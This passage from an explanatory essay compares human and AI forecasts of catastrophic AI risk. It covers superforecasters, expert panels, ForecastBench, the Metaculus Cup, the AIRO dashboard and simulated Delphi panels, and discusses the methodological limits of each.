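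Another reader argued that failing to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is weak. That failure does count against the concerned group, whose members also have more of their careers and sense of purpose tied to the answer. However, superforecasters earned their records largely on questions about the next year or so, where expecting little change usually works. The two groups disagree about whether that expectation still holds for AI, so the records can't settle the dispute.

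Generalists with good records don't all think like the skeptics, either. Samotsvety Forecasting is a group of forecasters with very strong track records, including some superforecasters. Thirteen of its members put the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 at 25%. The group says it leans toward effective altruism because it recruited through friends, so its high estimate may partly reflect who joined. The figure is also hard to compare with the tournament's because a takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone.

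### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In a newer project, the institute surveys a larger panel about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes these surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. The same people answer over three years, so the institute can see who changes their mind.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the panel's most recent estimates of catastrophe, made in May and June 2026. Panelists considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

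| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid AI progress, this panel's figure for 2100 is lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without that assumption. Some experts may have become less worried since then, but the panel also recruits more widely, including economists and industry leaders. What officials hear from "AI experts" may therefore depend heavily on who was surveyed.

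Experts and superforecasters disagreed less about smaller AI disasters, which superforecasters considered more likely than experts did. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. So superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

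Superforecasters have also caught up with experts in how fast they expect AI to progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panelists' ratings, on a ten-point scale, of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, as given in spring 2026 and nine months earlier. Superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AI had outperformed top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happened, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

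That last question resolves according to the panel's opinion, so it is easy to misread. The first version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* misdescribed the answers to a question of this type, and the institute corrected it after a reader pointed out the mistake. If forecasters predict that 25% of panelists will later say progress was rapid, they are not giving rapid progress a 25% chance. A forecaster could be certain of the 25% share and still think rapid progress almost impossible.

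The panel is too new to show which group is more accurate, but one forecast allows an early check. METR measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete at least 80% of the time. When the spring survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Both groups again seem to have underestimated progress, this time by almost the same amount.

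More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1, because both groups thought it unlikely.

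## Whether AI forecasting systems can supply the same judgment

The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week to produce it. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting startup, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. At that price, an organization could ask about hundreds of risks and repeat the questions every week. It is less clear whether the organization should trust the answers, because most of the evidence comes from questions that resolve within months.

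### How a system arrives at a probability

The leading systems use general-purpose language models, like those behind ChatGPT, in a fixed series of steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the company Cassi AI that first splits a question into smaller ones. If the question is whether an EU country will restrict new data centers by September, the smaller questions might include whether a bill exists and how often such bills pass. The system then searches for recent information on each and discards whatever is old or irrelevant. Several models draft forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

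*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives some idea of which steps matter. In one live test, removing the search step made the Brier score 3.6 times as high. In a fall 2025 tournament, the five best systems beat the same models without the extra steps by about as much as models improve in nine months, and 86% of that tournament's winners combined several forecasts.

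Many systems also correct the final probability using results from earlier questions. The usual method, Platt scaling, is

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

where $p$ is the system's probability, $p'$ is the corrected one, and $a$ and $b$ are the numbers that would have worked best on past questions. If $a$ is 1.3 and $b$ is zero, 10% becomes about 5.4%. This improved the Brier scores of Metaculus's bots slightly, but it could badly distort an estimate of a rare disaster. The same correction turns 0.1% into about 0.013%, and ordinary questions provide almost no evidence about whether that is right. Some builders instead forbid their systems to go below a minimum such as 1%, which protects the score from a disastrous mistake but makes it impossible to report a smaller risk.

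### The parity claim

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that uses only yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half are "dataset" questions, which a computer generates from series such as stock prices, economic statistics and conflict records. The other half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

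In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still forecast more accurately than the best model, GPT-4.5. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (lower is better). In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters.

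The scores now appear on a scale called the Brier Index:

$$\text{index} = 100\,(1-\sqrt{BS})$$

In early July, the superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall, scoring 69.3 on an index where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. This ranking comes from *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, whose own system scored 67.7. By August, Cassi's system had moved ahead of the superforecasters on market questions, with 76.6 against 75.6. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

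The institute's statistical test estimated how often a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The result was 41% for Cassi's system and between 14% and 16% for those from xAI and Google DeepMind, so none of the gaps is statistically significant. But the test could have missed a real difference because the comparison includes very little human data.

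### Human scores from 2024 and prices in the prompt

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament project and sells superforecasters' forecasts, has criticized the comparison twice. It has an obvious interest in the result, but others can check most of its objections. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, while AI companies have kept submitting better systems. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the tournaments had found that teams did better.

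*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent reanalysis, counts 39 superforecasters and only 57 market questions from that round that have since resolved. The AI systems answered other questions, up to about 3,000 each. ForecastBench compares them by taking each forecaster's Brier score on market questions and subtracting the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' adjusted score runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, so Cassi's lead is far smaller than the uncertainty in their score.

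The adjustment seems to work reasonably well. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had benefited from easier questions and found that correcting for this hardly changed their score. The published index is more misleading. In April the superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, but by August their index had fallen to 75.6, even though none of their forecasts had changed. It fell because ForecastBench adds the market's average error back in before computing the index, and newer questions had raised that average.

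Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* also objects that dataset questions suit machines, which can look up a long data series and calculate a base rate for each question. The institute agrees that machines may have an advantage there, and puts more weight on market questions because they often concern one-off events. But some market questions are also about statistics, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

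The most serious objection is that a model can score well by copying market prices instead of making its own judgment. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question, and the institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. On 26 of 122 questions, GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price. However, GPT-4.5 isn't one of the systems for which the institute claims parity, and the superforecasters saw the prices too.

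Dominus calculates that someone who copied every price would get an index of about 70.9 on market questions. Cassi's system scored 5.7 points higher than that and the superforecasters 4.7 points higher, so neither was just copying the price it saw. Most entries scored lower than the copier would. The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than forecasting 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. That comparison slightly disadvantages the forecasters, because it uses the price on the due date, and they had seen one ten days older.

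The institute had conceded several of these points when it announced the result, warning that comparisons with the 2024 forecasts become less reliable over time and that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It plans a new round with superforecasters in fall 2026, with new dataset questions and questions that ask for quantiles. It also publishes a leaderboard that excludes models with access to market prices. It told Dominus that the due-date price is a fair standard for systems that can search for current information.

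The comparison is also biased in the other direction. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained that it compared one model's forecast with the median of a human crowd, which benefits from averaging. This bias matters less for a system like Cassi's, which already combines several models.

### The Metaculus Cup

In four quarterly contests that Metaculus ran from mid-2024 to mid-2025, a team of its professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots. The professionals were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated from Metaculus data that the best AI systems would score about 31 and top professionals 36.

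On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hundreds of people and systems entered. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship would spread to at least five people who hadn't been aboard. In the previous cup, a bot run by Metaculus came 33rd out of 1,130.

AI systems took three of the top five places, including first, among hundreds of entrants, which is harder to explain by luck than a single win would be. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, and at the time of the report it was also leading a separate contest for AI systems. However, the best human forecasters don't necessarily enter the cup, and its questions all resolve within about four months. The scoring also rewards forecasters for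 being close to the truth for longest, which probably helps a system that can check the news constantly.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

On September 11, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard of AI forecasts about catastrophes. The Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, asks four AI models the same questions and reports the median answer. It uses the eligible models that score highest on an index of general AI capability, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

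The main questions are about the chance that an event kills at least 10% of humanity, either from any cause or with AI as the immediate cause, over periods ranging from six months to the rest of the century. Others are about the loss of human control to AI and the total harm from human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. That harm can be measured in deaths, illness or money. One threshold, for example, is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The table compares the models' estimates with the answers that human experts on the institute's panel gave to similar questions in May and June.

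| Catastrophe | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

For AI catastrophe by 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two must both have been at about 4.5% or higher. Three of the four answers were therefore similar, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent forecasters, because the models come from just two companies and probably learned from much of the same text. A few weeks later, Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gave the 2050 figure as less than 5%. News, a new model in the group or random variation in the answers could have caused the change.

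The institute trusts these forecasts mainly because of the result on ForecastBench, which is indirect evidence at best. Cassi's system reached the top there with its own search and combination steps, whereas AIRO takes a plain median of four general models. More importantly, no one knows whether accuracy on market questions carries over to forecasts of catastrophe, for either machines or superforecasters.

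Harford sees an advantage in AIRO's questions about smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths, because people can observe such losses and may learn something from them about larger risks. These questions could give the models a track record on AI harm within a few years. To apply that record to forecasts of the death of 10% of humanity, someone would still need a reason to think that the same causes produce both kinds of loss, as astronomers have for small and large asteroids.

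AI systems also seem to share human forecasters' weakness at predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' famous Millennium Problems that year, and the essay counts this as another failure. Starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly may work badly in a field that changes this fast. Staff at the institute said that telling a model to assume rapid progress doesn't help, because the model just raises all its AI estimates without working out the consequences.

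### Simulated experts

A second approach copies the expert panel instead of the forecasting tournament. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) use a language model for every role in the Delphi method, including the organizer's. They give each of five copies of the model a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. Repeating the nine-expert ransomware study described earlier took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

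Nobody can observe the true values of most quantities in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz look for ways the method could fail. They require it to be accurate and calibrated on similar quantities that people can check, and to improve when given relevant evidence. They also test whether it agrees with human experts, but treat agreement only as supporting evidence because experts can be wrong.

In the accuracy test, the panels predicted how often an AI agent had succeeded at hacking tasks, given the results of all the other agents. Panels using the two leading models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' results. The panels were worse at expressing uncertainty. The ranges that the simulated experts considered plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, though Lorenz and Fritz warn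 against reading these as calibrated intervals.

For the evidence test, the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks. The correlation between the panel's estimates and the results was negative on two of the three benchmarks (−0.22 and −0.40), but rose to 0.97 and 0.92 when the panel had all the information. Guessing the average of the remaining results would produce a negative correlation, because that average is slightly lower when the missing result is high. Almost all of the improvement came from learning which AI agent was involved. The test therefore shows that the model can recognise which agents are strong, which is very different from judging what criminals would do with one.

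The third test compared the simulated panels with human ones. In a study of how much AI helps people create malware, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by an average of 5 percentage points. But the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so they can't both have been accurate. A simulated panel that matches one has to disagree with the other.

Even a single, united human panel would be a poor standard. If $T$ is the true value, $H$ the human estimate and $M$ the machine's, the gap between the two estimates is

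$$M-H = (M-T)-(H-T)$$

Comparing an AI system's forecasts with those of experts can't reveal an error they share. If the true risk is 5% and both estimate 15%, they agree perfectly but are too high by a factor of three. Shared errors are likely because language models learn from the reports and papers that experts write and read. Agreement with experts is useful evidence of a system's accuracy only to the extent that the experts have been shown to be accurate, and nobody has shown this for risks like these.

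Disagreement can be more informative. In the ransomware study, the panels estimated, assuming criminals had very capable AI, how many groups would be active and how many attacks each would attempt. The last row is the product of the two medians.

| Estimate | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
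| Total attempts | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

All else equal, an analyst who used Opus 4.1 would expect about 19 times as much damage as one who used GPT-5.1. Both panels mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement, so their written reasons didn't explain the gap.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of simulated expert. In the first round, forecasts typically differed by 2.4 percentage points between experts played by the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same expert. After the feedback, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Five simulated experts from one model therefore share largely the same errors, so averaging their forecasts helps little, and the narrow spread of their final answers would give a false impression of certainty.

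The feedback also pulled an expert who had read a question correctly toward the others' mistake, a problem that organizers of human panels would recognize. The question asked for the average ransom, and the briefing listed both a typical payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. Lorenz and Fritz wanted the average among victims who do pay, but four of the five experts in each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. In the Opus 4.1 panel, the one expert who had understood the question said $575,000, saw that the others were much lower, and moved to $275,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the model's reasoning, then rewrote the question and ran it again. This would have been much harder with a human panel that had already disbanded.

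### Conditional questions

Estimating how a policy would change a risk requires conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, the systems of the time did not seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. Experts consulted for the essay in 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. A new test is under way.

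AIRO already relies on this ability. It asks each model how its estimate would change if AI capability in six months turned out to be at the 75th percentile of the model's own forecast. Under that condition, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The institute has also published preliminary forecasts for different policies. Without results from the new test, there is little basis for relying on either set of estimates.

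A good conditional forecast may still not show a policymaker what effect a policy would have. Suppose governments pass strict AI laws mainly after serious accidents. Catastrophe could then be more likely in worlds with strict laws, even if the laws reduce the risk. To separate correlation from causation, the institute is experimenting with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what the decision caused. This could show whether AI systems confuse the two, although a game is much simpler than the world.

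### A comparison score for human experts

An AI system can help compare experts who answered different questions, even if it is wrong about catastrophe. Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, but if the same system answers both experts' questions on the same dates as they do, its score gives a rough measure of how hard each set was, much as the market price does on ForecastBench. Suppose one expert scores 0.15 on questions where the system scores 0.18, and another scores 0.10 where the system scores 0.09. The second expert has the better Brier score, but only the first did better than the system, whose forecasts cost a few dollars.

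An organization could also show experts the system's forecast after they have given their own, then let them revise their own. Comparing the revised forecast's score with the system's would show what the expert adds, since an expert who copied the system would get the same score. Someone with inside knowledge of a company or a laboratory might add a lot. It would take about 100 questions to tell a modest improvement from luck.

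The first answers would have to be the expert's own, which is becoming harder to ensure. The Metaculus review cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from a language model made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. An expert who takes the test at home could submit a machine's answers. A correlation of 0.99 with a well-known system's answers would be suspicious but not proof, since two good forecasters will often agree. The organization could avoid the problem by supervising the test, or it could allow AI and test the combination it will be paying for.

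None of this works for the catastrophe question itself, because the AI system's accuracy on it is as unknown as the expert's. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 40% shouldn't lose marks because AIRO's estimate is 12.3%. The gap is still worth looking into, starting with whether both estimates were for the same question.
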